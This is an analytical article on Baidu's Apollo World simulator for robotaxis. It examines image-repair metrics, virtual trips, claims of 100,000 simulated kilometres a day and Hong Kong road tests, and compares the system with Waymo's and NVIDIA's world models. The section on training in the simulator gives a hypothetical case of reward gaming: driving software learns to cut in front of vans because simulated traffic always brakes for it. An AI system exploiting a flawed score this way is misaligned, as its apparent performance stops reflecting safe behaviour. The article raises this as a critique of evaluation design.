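Baidu's score of 28.36 means a typical error of about 3.8% of the brightness range, compared with 4.2% for SplatAD. SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark, and LPIPS compares features from an image-recognition network. Baidu leads on all three measures. SplatAD matches Baidu on pulse strength and is a tenth of a point better at predicting which beams return nothing.

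Baidu's lead in depth accuracy is less certain than it looks. The depth error is a median of squared errors, so if the unit is square metres, Baidu's 0.005 means about 7 centimetres and the 0.020 it lists for *SplatAD* means about 14. *SplatAD* gives its own error only as 0.02, and Baidu added the third decimal place. The unrounded error could be from 0.015 to 0.025, which would still leave Baidu well ahead. But NeuRAD's 0.01 could be as low as 0.005, which would match Baidu's. A median also doesn't reflect how large the worst errors are. The Chamfer distance would, and *SplatAD* reports it, but Baidu left it out of this comparison.

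Each test frame lies on the path the real car took, between two frames used for the reconstruction. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) warns that rendering flaws may make closed-loop simulation less faithful when the driving software takes the car off that path. A software update that makes the car change lanes a second early would do this.

The SplatAD paper did test this on PandaSet, another public dataset, by moving the ego vehicle sideways and measuring how far the rendered images, as a group, differed from real ones. On the metric it used, a relative of FID, SplatAD's score worsened from 276 on the recorded path to 521 at two metres and 647 at three. NeuRAD's score went from 377 to 629 at three metres, so it scored better than SplatAD at roughly the width of a lane. A method's lead on the recorded path can therefore disappear away from it,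 where image quality matters most for simulation. Baidu did not repeat the test.

### Training a generator to make repairs

To fix these flaws, Baidu passes the drawn views through Generative World. In this mode, an added branch of the network takes the view of the rebuilt street as input and guides the generator to produce a cleaner image. NVIDIA has adapted OmniDreams for similar repairs, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*.

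Training requires pairs of flawed and correct images, but there is usually no real photograph from a position where no car has been. *Difix3D+* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose method Baidu follows, therefore created flawed views from positions that did have real photographs. It stopped some reconstructions after 25 to 75% of the normal training, which left them blurred and full of gaps. It also reconstructed a street, rendered it from a path one to six metres to the side, built a second reconstruction from those images and used it to render the original path. These final images had flaws typical of a sideways move, and could be paired with the real photographs taken along the original path.

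Baidu's team used unfinished reconstructions and shifted camera positions to make training pairs from 700 scenes. It used another 600 scenes to make pairs for inserted vehicles. It cut a vehicle out of a real image, removed the shadow, changed the colour and lighting, and put the vehicle back, or replaced it with a 3D model. The network learned to restore the original image, including the shadow. The 1,300 scenes last ten seconds each and total only 3.6 hours, but the network had already been trained on the 458 hours of driving used for the layout version.

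The generator first goes through the same three training stages as that version. A fourth stage then compares its finished camera images with the real ones and reduces

L = pixel difference + λ₁ × LPIPS + λ₂ × Gram difference

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. The last part compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly different visual features occur together across an image, regardless of where they occur. If the network cannot tell exactly where each leaf on a tree belongs, the pixel difference favours a green blur, because a sharp leaf in the wrong place counts as an error twice. The Gram difference favours leaves that look like leaves, even if they are in slightly the wrong places.

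### What the repairs improve

Baidu's team tested the generator on scenes with rendering flaws, reinserted objects or both. For FID and its video equivalent FVD, as for LPIPS, lower is better:

| Version | Steps | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View without repair | – | 25.56 | 0.872 | 0.327 | 78.3 | 579.2 |
| Whole-clip generator | 35 | 27.04 | 0.852 | 0.288 | 26.3 | 214.9 |
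| Fast generator | 4 | 26.26 | 0.841 | 0.300 | 26.1 | 226.9 |
| Fast, fourth stage without Gram part | 4 | 28.30 | 0.879 | 0.248 | 28.0 | 279.1 |
| Fast, fourth stage with Gram part | 4 | 27.66 | 0.865 | 0.252 | 24.7 | 208.9 |

The repairs clearly help. Compared with no repair, the final version cuts FID by more than two thirds and is closer to the real images pixel by pixel. Only SSIM is slightly worse, so some local patterns match the real street less well.

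Adding the Gram part lowered FID from 28.0 to 24.7 and FVD by a quarter, but PSNR fell from 28.30 to 27.66, which means about 16% more squared error. SSIM and LPIPS also got slightly worse. Unlike FID and FVD, these three scores compare each image with its real counterpart. The images therefore look more like real street scenes but match the actual street in front of the car slightly less closely. Baidu kept the Gram part in the final version, which makes sense if blur confuses the autonomy stack more than small misplacements do. The team did not test this by running the stack on both versions.

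The benefit of the fourth stage as a whole is harder to judge because Baidu trained the earlier generators on images 800 pixels wide and used 1,280 pixels in the fourth stage. Part of the gain over the earlier fast generator may come from the higher resolution.

### What the repairs could invent

In Baidu's examples, the generator restores road markings, signs, traffic lights and a badly blurred bus, all of which affect how a car should drive. When the blurred image contains too little information, the generator has to fill in the missing detail and can get it wrong. It could turn an unreadable speed limit into the wrong number or a blurred red light into a green one. It might also remove real debris from the road as if it were a rendering flaw.

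Wu and colleagues write that their model has to "hallucinate" fine details or even larger areas where the recordings show little, and more so as the camera moves away from the recorded views. A good-looking repair can be misleading. On one set of scenes, repairing the rendered views directly made them look far more realistic, cutting FID from 134.65 to 49.87, but brought them hardly any closer to the real images, raising PSNR only from 17.29 to 17.40.

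They reduced the problem by feeding repaired images back into the 3D reconstruction, so that later views had to agree with them. Baidu describes no such step and relies on the generator's limited memory of earlier frames. If a shop sign is blurred in the reconstruction, the generator could therefore give it different lettering when the robotaxi passes again.

Baidu's generator may also be freer to add made-up details than some others. Zhang, Tóthová and colleagues' network corrects the flawed image directly in one step without adding noise, partly to preserve the structure of the scene. Baidu's network builds a new image from noise, using the flawed one as a guide. Wu and colleagues found that a higher noise level led to more invented pixels that contradicted the real image, although their network differs from Baidu's.

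Such errors would barely affect the published scores. In an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a traffic light's lamp might cover 100 pixels, or about 0.01% of the picture, so the wrong colour would hardly change the PSNR. Baidu does not count objects that the repairs add, remove or alter. It also gives only camera results for this mode and does not make clear whether the lidar data goes through the generator too. If the lidar data comes straight from the blobs, a bollard that the generator adds to the image would have no matching lidar points.

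Baidu already has the data for a better test, because its cars have driven many streets repeatedly, presumably sometimes in different lanes. The team could rebuild a street from drives in the right-hand lane, generate the view from the left-hand lane and compare it with a real drive there. Light and traffic would differ, but the signs, road markings and kerbs should match, and an object detector could list any that the generator had added, lost or changed.

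## Complete virtual trips and the claims about mileage

Baidu's driving software can complete whole trips, or virtual rides, with reactive traffic, generated sensor data and, in some places, rebuilt streets. The technical report includes pictures of a few of these rides.

### How the driving software connects to the simulator

*Apollo World* reports that the simulator runs the autonomy stack from Apollo Go's cars and that the stack's navigation guidance specifies only the route. The stack still has to choose when to change lanes, which gap to take and how hard to brake.

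The stack has to detect other road users in the generated images and lidar data, so the test covers perception as well as planning. A simpler simulator could give the stack a list of their positions, but the test would then miss crashes caused by failing to detect a grey van at dusk, for example.

The simulator also has to account for the time the software takes to make decisions. At the launch, Wang said that the software has 1/30 of a second for a safety decision, according to the Securities Times text on 东方财富网. A car at 50 km/h travels almost half a metre in that time. Real traffic keeps moving while the car's computer works, but a simulator can pause traffic until the computer finishes, which would let software that is too slow for the road pass the test. Engineers can prevent this by delaying each command by the time the car's own computer would need. The technical report does not mention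 such a correction and gives no figures for delay.

### Four dangerous encounters

Baidu's team shows four short encounters, each as a row of five moments with the camera image, the lidar scan and the stack's steering, brake and throttle. In the first, a car emerges in front of the robotaxi, which brakes and lets it go. In the second, a rider on a two-wheeler backs up as the robotaxi slows almost to a stop. In the third, the car ahead steers around a fallen traffic cone, revealing it to the robotaxi, which brakes and then drives on. In the last, the robotaxi brakes for a dog crossing the road.

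In the cone scene, the rear lights of the car ahead come on as it moves around the cone, although Baidu does not list lights as part of a layout. The generator has apparently learned that cars' rear lights often come on in this situation. This makes the scene more useful, because the autonomy stack may treat the lights as an early warning. However, the generator could also mistakenly put brake lights on a car that isn't slowing down.

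The technical report does not explain what moves the dog. It gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians as examples of agents that Agent Dynamics moves. If an engineer set the dog's path in advance, the scene tests whether the stack detects an animal and brakes, but not how the car and the dog interact.

Another demonstration shows a robotaxi approaching a junction, then three continuations in which it turns left, drives straight on or turns right.

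These scenes are illustrations that all end well, and Baidu does not report how many others it ran or how many ended badly. The only published figures from runs with the stack in control are the collision rates from the comparison of replayed and reactive traffic. The technical report does not make clear whether the stack in that comparison drove on generated sensor data or received the positions of other road users directly.

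### Four trips from one hotel

The four virtual rides start at the SkyCity Marriott Hotel on Hong Kong's airport island. They go to the headquarters of the Civil Aviation Department, an airport office tower, a shopping mall and a car park. A map shows the routes, with camera and lidar frames from points along them. All the destinations are close to the airport, so the trips were probably only a few kilometres long.

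In a second demonstration, the robotaxi drives the same stretch of road in light, medium and heavy traffic. Baidu's team shows frames from matching positions in the three runs. This is practical because engineers can check a route in rush-hour traffic at any time of day.

Baidu again provides pictures but no results. It does not report how many trips it started, how many reached their destination, how often the robotaxi hit something or how often a human would have had to intervene.

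Baidu's team presents virtual rides as a way to test the software before Apollo Go enters a new city, including on routes its cars have never recorded. The Hong Kong rides don't demonstrate this, because Apollo Go has been licensed to test there since November 2024 and began testing on the airport island. The technical report also doesn't specify whether these rides used layouts or blocks of rebuilt streets, which require earlier recordings.

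The launch accounts cover more of the trip than the technical report does. 机器之心 writes that the robotaxi can accept an order, pick up the passenger and drop them off, and that several virtual cars can do this at once. In National Business Daily's *百度首次披露Apollo World具身世界模型* (2026), Yang calls these "virtual orders" and says they can start and end anywhere in the virtual city. The technical report covers only the driving between origin and destination. It has no example of the robotaxi pulling in at a crowded hotel entrance, waiting while someone loads suitcases and finding a gap to pull out.

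### Why a whole trip tests more

A robotaxi might let two cars merge ahead of it and then be unable to reach the turning lane before the next junction. If each encounter is tested separately, letting the cars in counts as a pass, and the next test begins with the robotaxi already in the correct lane. On a complete virtual trip, it is still in the wrong lane and has to wait for a gap, push in, or drive on and find another route. Each choice leads to different traffic.

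Small failure rates also add up over a trip. If the software handles each encounter correctly with probability *p*, and the encounters are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them is

P(no failure) = pⁿ

机器之心 notes that a trip may pass through dozens of junctions. If software handles 99.9% of encounters successfully and each encounter is independent, it would fail on about one in twenty trips with 50 encounters. Real encounters are not independent, since the next encounter is often harder for a robotaxi that has stopped in an awkward place. Only a test without resets between encounters can measure that effect.

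The simulator also has to keep its video realistic for the whole trip. A 15-minute ride at ten frames a second requires 9,000 frames, while the clips in Baidu's tests of layout-based generation had about 100. If the robotaxi brakes for no apparent reason in the twelfth minute, the driving software may have made an error, or the generated street may have degraded into something that looked like an obstacle. A success rate for virtual rides would be hard to interpret unless someone checked the cause of each failure.

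### Real tests on the same island

Apollo Go's real cars also drive on the airport island, and Hong Kong's Transport Department has gradually loosened its conditions. In February 2026 it allowed operators in a control centre to monitor the cars, in addition to the backup operators on board, according to Global Times' *World’s first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system* (2026). On 23 July it approved tests with nobody in the car, which began on 27 July.

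The department said in the Hong Kong government's *自動車無人駕駛測試首日運作暢順* (2026) that the first day went largely smoothly and the cars remained stable in the rain. The routes include roundabouts, junctions where the cars must give way, and traffic at different times of day. Remote operators watch from the control centre, and each car has a purple label so that other drivers know it is on a driverless test. The department requires insurance and a data recorder in each car, and inspects the tests on site. It did not publish the number of interventions, and its announced conditions do not include simulation results.

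Baidu still begins in a new district with people in the cars, whatever it has tested virtually. In Tung Chung and Sunny Bay, the nearby areas on Lantau Island, backup operators remain on board while Baidu tests remote operation, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港運輸署批准機場島進行無人駕駛測試* (2026). On 11 August, the department approved a new project in which four cars will connect the high-speed rail terminus in West Kowloon with the airport railway. Each car must have an operator on board throughout the tests, according to the government's announcement, *西九空鐵聯運自動車測試項目獲批* (2026). Baidu is running the project with the rail company MTR and the Airport Authority, and the partners plan regular commercial service in 2027, according to the news agency's *高鐵轉機更便捷 香港批准“空鐵聯運”自動車測試* (2026).

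The mileage behind the July approval was modest. The department said that all test projects in Hong Kong had together driven more than 240,000 kilometres, with eight licences and 65 vehicles. Lam (2026), in *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests as Baidu expands trials*, had reported seven licences and 63 vehicles as of June. Yang Nan, a Baidu vice-president, said that Apollo Go alone had passed 240,000 kilometres by the end of May. If both figures are right and up to date, Baidu did nearly all the test driving in Hong Kong.

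This matters for the simulator because people in Hong Kong drive on the left. Zhang Xinyu, who heads a local smart-transport alliance, points out in the news agency's *“車內無司機”* (2026) that the leading self-driving companies all come from places where cars have the steering wheel on the left, so their systems have to adapt. He believes Baidu's tests have probably overcome this. The simulated traffic has the same problem. Apollo Go's 240,000 kilometres in Hong Kong are about 0.06% of its worldwide total, so unless Baidu gave the Hong Kong recordings extra weight, Agent Dynamics has learned almost entirely from people who drive on the right.

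DoNews's *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, presents the Hong Kong tests as the moment when Baidu needed Apollo World, but does not report that virtual rides played any part in the approval. The island would still be a good place to check the simulator. Baidu could send real and virtual cars along the same routes in similar traffic and compare how long they wait at give-way junctions and how often they brake hard.

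### What 100,000 kilometres a day would take

Accounts of the launch differ on the source of the 100,000-kilometre figure. Reuters attributes it to Baidu, as "up to 100,000 km" a day. 机器之心 and the Securities Times credit unnamed industry insiders with both the figure and the accompanying comparison, that one day of virtual driving equals about three years of continuous driving by one test car with a safety operator. DoNews attributes the distance to Baidu and the comparison to an industry estimate that Baidu cited. Some accounts, including Gasgoo's *Let AI Train AI, Baidu First Reveals Apollo World Model* (2026), omit "up to". The figure is probably a maximum capacity, and Baidu has not disclosed how far its virtual cars drive on a normal day.

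The comparison implies that the test car drives

100,000 km / (3 × 365 days) ≈ 91 km a day

At an average of 30 km/h, this is three hours of driving. A test car driven eight hours a day would cover 240 km a day and reach 100,000 km in about 14 months. Three years is a generous estimate of the time saved, even allowing for charging and repairs.

Comparing the simulator with a single car also exaggerates its scale. Apollo Go's real fleet drove roughly 370,000 kilometres a day in the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times the most that Baidu says Apollo World can simulate in a day. The simulator's advantage is that engineers can test unfinished software and choose what happens during a trip, which they cannot do with passengers on board.

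At 30 km/h, 100,000 kilometres takes about 3,333 hours of driving:

3,333 hours / 24 hours ≈ 139 cars

To simulate 100,000 kilometres a day, Baidu would need about 139 simulated cars running day and night in real time, or about 417 if the simulator took three seconds to compute each second of driving. At ten frames a second, that distance comes to 120 million frames a day, about seven times as many as Baidu used to train the sensor generator.

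A company of Baidu's size could probably run 139 simulations at once, so the claim is plausible. But the technical report doesn't state how fast the simulations run, how much computing they need or how many processors they use, although real-time speed is one of Baidu's proposed criteria for judging world models. It's also unclear whether all 100,000 kilometres would include generated camera and lidar data. Moving boxes around a map takes far less computing than generating 14 sensor streams, so a high mileage would be easier to reach if Baidu counted drives without sensor data.

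Virtual mileage can also include repeats of the same road. 机器之心 describes how engineers can change a road's setting to a rainforest, a desert, a coast or a snowy wood. If the robotaxi drives one kilometre in ten such settings, Baidu could count ten kilometres, though the lanes and junctions are the same each time. The repeats can be useful when the new light or weather makes other cars harder to detect, but they add almost nothing when only the trees change.

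The article itself gives a good reason not to rely on mileage. It argues that a real car can drive several hundred thousand kilometres in ordinary traffic without meeting the situations engineers want to test. The same is true of a virtual car, unless engineers deliberately create those situations. Baidu has not disclosed what share of its virtual driving consists of difficult encounters rather than open road.

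### Whether virtual driving can replace road tests

In Gasgoo's report of the talks, Yang says that Baidu releases a new software version to passengers only after it has driven more than 700,000 kilometres on the road with a safety operator and without a dangerous situation. At its maximum rate, Apollo World would cover that distance in seven days, while a hundred test cars each driving 91 kilometres a day would need 11 weeks.

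The seven-day figure comes from arithmetic. Baidu has said only that it aims to do fewer of those road tests, and has not claimed that a week in the simulator can replace them. Lucia reported from the launch that the system is meant to cut costly road testing, and Baidu's team writes in the technical report that virtual rides can reduce reliance on it when the service expands. Neither account gives the number of kilometres saved so far or compares virtual results with real ones.

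Gasgoo adds that every new city or larger service area requires a new round of validation. Apollo Go's record in Hong Kong suggests that such a round can be much shorter than 700,000 kilometres. When the company began driverless tests there, it had driven about a third of that distance in the city, over about a year and a half and presumably with several software versions. Those tests are less demanding than a public service, and the software had also driven in other cities. Even so, multiplying 700,000 kilometres by the number of new cities would exaggerate what virtual driving could save.

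The saving depends on whether the simulator finds the problems that road tests find, and even 700,000 kilometres without a problem would reveal little about the rarest crashes. Baidu should have the records to test the simulator, because its safety operators must have reported dangerous situations with older software versions, which the company then fixed. It could run those versions in Apollo World without staging the known situations and count how many of the problems turned up. Finding 18 out of 20 would give Baidu a reason to shorten its road tests, but finding only six would mean that the simulator missed most of the known problems, even at 100,000 kilometres a day.

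### Whether the software also learns in the simulator

Reuters mentions training, and TechNode's *Baidu launches Apollo World model to train robotaxis in simulated environments* (2026) mentions both training and testing. National Business Daily mentions only testing and validation, in a sentence that also appears word for word in Securities Times. That sentence therefore probably comes from Baidu's announcement, which makes it the best evidence of what the company said it was doing at the time.

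Some of the disagreement may come from the word "training". In the strict sense, training means that the driving network drives in the simulator, is scored, and is then adjusted to score better, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Agent Dynamics. In a looser sense, it can mean that engineers find a failure in a virtual test and correct it in the next version. Gasgoo writes that Baidu uses the results of virtual tests to update its cars, which fits the looser definition but would count as testing under the strict one.

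The technical report lists training as a purpose but contains no experiment in which the autonomy stack learned from virtual driving. Its conclusion mentions only "exploring the use of simulated experience for policy learning", where a policy is whatever turns the car's observations into driving decisions. The idea is feasible, since other teams have trained driving software by reinforcement learning in virtual reconstructions of streets, and Baidu's team cites some of their work. Baidu may already be doing this, but it has published no evidence of it.

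Scoring is an obstacle because Baidu has no reliable way to tell driving errors from unrealistic traffic, which is a bigger problem in training than in testing. Suppose the score rewards progress and penalises collisions, and simulated vans always brake when the robotaxi pulls out in front of them. Pulling out then saves time and is never penalised, so after enough practice the software would do it routinely. An engineer watching a test may notice how hard the van had to brake, but a training program will take this into account only if the score includes it.

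## World models at Waymo, NVIDIA and Pony.ai

Baidu is one of several companies building simulated traffic for self-driving cars. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, adapted a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, which has the same parent company. The chipmaker NVIDIA built OmniDreams, the generator whose training recipe Baidu followed. Pony.ai, a Chinese competitor of Apollo Go, says its driving software learns by driving in a simulator. Baidu's team says it is still exploring this approach.

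The systems differ in what moves the traffic, which sensors they imitate, what the companies use them for and how much an outsider can check:

| | Waymo World Model | OmniDreams | PonyWorld | Apollo World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What moves other road users | Engineers' layouts, otherwise apparently the generator | Recordings or a separate traffic service | A model of how traffic reacts, with no published design | Agent Dynamics, a trained network |
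| Generated sensors | Cameras and lidar | One or four cameras | Not disclosed | Ten cameras and four lidars |
| Training or testing | Both, by different accounts | Testing, with training as a possible use | Mainly training | Testing, with training as a stated purpose |
| Public evidence | Demonstration videos | Paper with measurements, code, single-camera model | Company statements | Technical report with measurements |

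### How Waymo adapted Genie 3

Waymo based its world model on an earlier one, Genie 3, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter presented in *Genie 3* (2025). A user describes a place in words, and Genie 3 generates it as video at 24 frames a second while the user moves around in it. Each frame depends on the earlier ones and on the user's latest input, so Genie 3 would meet Baidu's two requirements for a world model. It keeps the scene consistent by referring back to frames it generated up to about a minute earlier, without building a 3D copy of the place. In one example, the trees beside a building stay the same as they go in and out of view.

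*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) announced the driving version of Genie 3 on 6 February 2026. Waymo argues that most driving simulators learn only from recordings from the developer's own cars, so they have little basis for simulating anything those cars haven't encountered. Genie 3 had already learned from a large and varied collection of videos. Elephants, for example, are rare in driving data, but there is plenty of other video of them.

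Genie 3 produces only video, so Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data for its cars' sensors. Waymo does not explain how it did this or how the model keeps images and distances consistent. It may represent lidar scans as images, as Baidu does.

Engineers can control the model with language, a layout or driving inputs. Language can change the time of day or the weather, or create an entirely invented scene. A layout can change the road, set the traffic lights and determine what other road users do. Driving inputs can send the car along a different path from the recorded one. Waymo says that views from a street rebuilt with Gaussian splatting break down when the new path strays too far from the original, while its own model still produces a realistic scene.

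Waymo's example of a driving input is a "what if" question, such as whether a car that gave way to another driver could safely have gone first. The simulator can show what the car's cameras would have recorded if it had pulled out, but the answer depends on whether the other driver would have braked. An engineer who sets the other car's behaviour through the layout therefore also determines the result.

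The alternative is to let the generator decide what the other car does, but Genie 3, the underlying model, has a known weakness here. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list accurate interaction between several independent agents among its unsolved problems. Waymo may have improved this with further training, or it may connect a separate traffic model. It has expertise in such models, since it runs the public competition whose realism measure Baidu used. However, the announcement doesn't mention a traffic model, and none of the examples shows how the same driver responds to two different actions by the robotaxi.

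### Elephants, floods and dashcam videos

Most of Waymo's demonstrations show situations its cars have rarely or never encountered, including a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, snow on a street lined with palm trees, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a car-sized tumbleweed. Others show more likely events, such as a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, a car with furniture balanced on its roof and a reckless driver who leaves the road.

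These scenes can test whether the driving software treats an unfamiliar object as an obstacle. A perception network trained to recognise cars, cyclists and pedestrians might not handle an elephant correctly, and engineers can check this in simulation. But simulations of rarer events are harder to verify. Waymo presumably has few or no lidar recordings of elephants, so it cannot easily measure whether the generated laser points have the right shape and density. If the software fails to brake for a generated elephant, the cause could be a gap in its training or unrealistic lidar data.

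Waymo can also convert a dashcam or phone video into a simulation of what its sensors would have recorded. Its examples are drives in Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park in Utah. Waymo says these simulations have the highest degree of realism and factuality because they start from real footage. That is true of the part of the scene that was filmed, but a single forward-facing camera records no distances and nothing behind the car, so the model has to estimate or invent the rest.

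Two other limits of Genie 3 matter more for driving than for games. It often produces readable text only when the user's description includes that text, and it cannot reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy. If a speed limit sign is illegible, the simulated street is a poor test of whether a car obeys the limit. Waymo's layouts may solve part of this problem, but the company lists only roads, traffic lights and road users as things the layouts control.

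Longer scenes need more computing and are harder to keep stable, so Waymo built a more efficient version of the model. Its simulated scenes include a drive up a steep street past motorcyclists and another around a stopped vehicle on a freeway. Another demonstration follows a real encounter with a car coming the wrong way, then switches to generated camera and lidar data as the robotaxi evades it. Waymo describes the efficient version as real-time and says it cuts computing dramatically, but gives no figures for either claim.

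### What Waymo has published

Waymo's announcement contains only demonstrations, with no image scores, lidar accuracy measurements or collision rates, and the company does not appear to have published a technical report since. The most useful missing result is a comparison of how its driving software behaves in real scenes and in generated copies of them. Waymo supported this kind of test in *Drive&Gen* and may well have repeated it internally.

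As with Baidu, accounts differ on whether the simulator trains the driving software or tests it. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes virtual worlds for the technology "to train on". Waymo writes that its software masters difficult scenarios in simulation before meeting them on the road, which sounds like training, but it does not describe a training method. It also writes that the model creates a more rigorous safety benchmark, which is a test. Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, presumably most of them in older simulators, since the company was only introducing this one.

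Google DeepMind has since released Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, it adds sound and more realistic movement, but only selected testers could use it when it was announced on 28 October 2026. It is not an obvious upgrade for driving, since Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3, and still lists interaction between several agents as unsolved. The suggested uses include film, education and robotics, but not driving. Waymo has not announced a move to the new model.

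Some Chinese coverage presents Baidu as ahead of Waymo. DoNews introduced its column on Apollo World by saying that Baidu had completed a whole taxi order in a virtual city while Waymo was still simulating elephants. This is opinion, and only partly fair. The column lists three strengths that get more emphasis in Apollo World: traffic agents, combined camera and lidar data, and complete trips. But the column also says that Waymo's model produces camera and lidar data. Its better argument is that an elephant matters mainly because of how nearby traffic reacts, such as whether the car ahead brakes and where the cyclist alongside goes. Baidu has published a method for simulating these reactions, and Waymo has not. Neither company has published results for complete trips, and Baidu has shown only pictures of them.

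### How OmniDreams draws the road

NVIDIA has published far more than Waymo. *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, a paper from June 2026, describes a generator with two billion parameters. NVIDIA built it from Cosmos, its general video model, and trained it on about four million driving clips from 15 countries. China was not one of them, which is one reason Baidu had to retrain the model before comparing it with Apollo World.

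OmniDreams produces only camera images. One version generates the view from the front camera. Another generates four views together, from a wide and a telescopic front camera and one camera on each side, but none from behind the car. The design can support seven cameras. At each step, the network receives a text prompt, a drawing that shows lanes, signs and boxes around road users, and its memory of recent frames. At the first step, it also receives a real opening image.

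OmniDreams draws other road users along paths that come from recordings or from a traffic service in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator. The paper's abstract describes a "highly responsive, reactive environment", which refers to how the images change when the ego vehicle moves. Whether a van brakes for the ego vehicle depends on the traffic service.

One version does let the network move objects. NVIDIA's team wanted to add things that rarely occur in driving data, such as unusual animals, by editing them into the opening image. This initially caused visual errors, because the image showed an animal where the drawing had no box. The team then trained a version with randomly removed boxes for moving road users, so that the network learned to continue their movement from earlier frames. An inserted animal can now cross the road without a box, but an engineer cannot set its path.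 The rest of the simulator also has no record of its position, so a collision check based on boxes would miss it.

This may also be how the dog in Baidu's demonstration crosses the road, but Baidu does not say.

### A half-second commitment

The four-camera version generates video in chunks of 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds at 30 frames a second. Before it can start a chunk, it needs as input the position of every road user throughout that chunk. In AlpaSim, the driving software therefore plans a path first. The simulator then fixes the movement of the car along that path, and of the other traffic, for the length of the chunk before the generator produces the images.

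At 50 km/h, a car covers 7.4 metres in that time. If a child becomes visible at the beginning of a chunk, the driving software can't respond until the next chunk. A real robotaxi would normally respond sooner, so a collision in the simulator may be due to the delay. The delay also puts slow-reacting software at less of a disadvantage, because it slows every system's response.

NVIDIA's team considered letting the software keep making decisions during a chunk without new images, and generating the chunk's images afterwards. The car could then change its path during the chunk, but only in response to old images, and the simulator would have to insert new images into a period that had already passed. The team chose the fixed path because it keeps events in order, and hopes future models will generate one frame at a time. The single-camera version already uses shorter chunks of eight frames,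 or 0.27 seconds.

### How fast OmniDreams runs

NVIDIA measured speed on the GB300, one of its data-centre processors:

| Setup | Driving time generated | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, one processor | 0.27 s | 0.118 s |
| Four cameras, one processor | 0.53 s | 1.289 s |
| Four cameras, four processors | 0.53 s | 0.330 s |
| Four cameras, 16 processors | 0.53 s | 0.151 s |

The generator produces images for one camera faster than real time on a single processor. Producing them for four cameras in real time takes more than one processor, and four are enough. These times don't include running the driving software or transferring images between machines, which a complete simulation also has to do.

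NVIDIA's fastest setup uses a lighter decoder, the part of the network that turns compressed data back into pictures. This change raised the Fréchet video distance, on which lower is better, from 24.8 to 45.4, and reduced the accuracy of a vehicle detector on the images from 0.400 to 0.376. Most of the loss is in appearance, since the detector still finds nearly as many vehicles. The published speed of 68 frames a second for one camera and the published distance of 24.8 come from different setups, so a user cannot get both at once.

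NVIDIA's times also allow a rough estimate of what Apollo World might need, since Baidu has published no speeds. On one processor, OmniDreams takes about 18.5 milliseconds per image for its two noise-removal steps and 1.6 milliseconds to decode it. Baidu's generator uses four steps, which would bring the total to about 38.6 milliseconds. Its 14 sensors produce 140 frames for every second of driving:

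140 × 38.6 ms ≈ 5.4 s of computing per second of driving

That is between five and six processors for each simulated car. The 139 cars needed for 100,000 kilometres a day would take about 750 processors. The real number could easily be several times higher or lower, depending on Baidu's network, image sizes and hardware. Still, the estimate suggests that a large company could afford the mileage Baidu claims, even with full sensor data, though it would be expensive.

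### Leaving the recorded path

NVIDIA's team ranked four driving models in OmniDreams and in NuRec, its simulator of rebuilt streets, counting only incidents near the recorded path. To examine what happens to the images as the car moves further from that path, the team let driving models steer in both simulators, saved their paths and replayed each one through both. It then grouped the videos by their average distance from the recorded path.

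The two simulators scored about the same close to the recorded path. Farther away, the rebuilt streets' score worsened quickly, while OmniDreams' score changed much less. This supports Waymo's similar claim about Gaussian splatting, which Waymo backed only with examples. It is also consistent with the tests in which SplatAD's images deteriorated as the car moved sideways.

Fréchet video distance favours a generator, however, because it does not measure whether the video shows the right street. OmniDreams can replace a hedge it has no data on with a plausible fence, with almost no effect on its score. In the same situation, a rebuilt street may show a torn and blurry hedge, which worsens its score but still lets the driving software detect that something blocks the view. The rebuilt street could therefore be the better simulation for a company testing one particular junction.

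The rebuilt streets also take much less computing to run than OmniDreams, as NVIDIA's team acknowledges. But OmniDreams needs no 3D reconstruction of each scene, only an opening image and a drawing of the road and traffic.

### Turning the generator into a driver

NVIDIA also trained a copy of OmniDreams to drive, since a network that can predict the next images of a street has presumably learned something about how traffic moves. Baidu has not reported doing this. The modified network receives images from two front cameras and the car's movements over the past 1.6 seconds, and predicts the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. It doesn't have to finish generating the future images to do this, so the large network runs only once for each plan.

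The team compared it with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA with about five times as many parameters. In 574 scenes of 20 seconds each, the share with a collision fell from 6.9% to 4.2%:

| Collisions | Alpamayo 1.5 | Driver built from OmniDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Side | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Rear | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| All | 6.9% | 4.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from rear collisions. In the Tongji University tests, replayed cars could not react, so they often hit the ego vehicle from behind when it slowed down. NVIDIA does not specify whether the traffic in this comparison reacted. If it followed recordings, the new driver may have fewer rear collisions only because it keeps closer to the recorded speed. Front collisions, which are more likely to be the driver's fault, fell from about six scenes to about five, a difference that could easily be chance.

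The result is promising for such a small model, though the team calls it preliminary. The network learned from recorded drives, by predicting the path the human driver took, rather than inside a simulator. NVIDIA lists training among the purposes of OmniDreams, and Baidu does the same for Apollo World, but both have published only evaluations.

### What Baidu shares with NVIDIA and what it added

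The two systems share their first three training stages, which *Apollo World* credits to NVIDIA. Both also draw lanes and boxes to guide each camera view, accept a text prompt, and store results from earlier frames to continue a scene.

Baidu added lidar and fisheye cameras, a way to match views between sensors using sensing rays, and a fourth training stage for images based on rebuilt streets. OmniDreams exchanges information between all its cameras at each moment, while Baidu's network does so only between sensors with overlapping views. NVIDIA has its own version for repairing views of rebuilt streets, which starts from the flawed image instead of pure noise.

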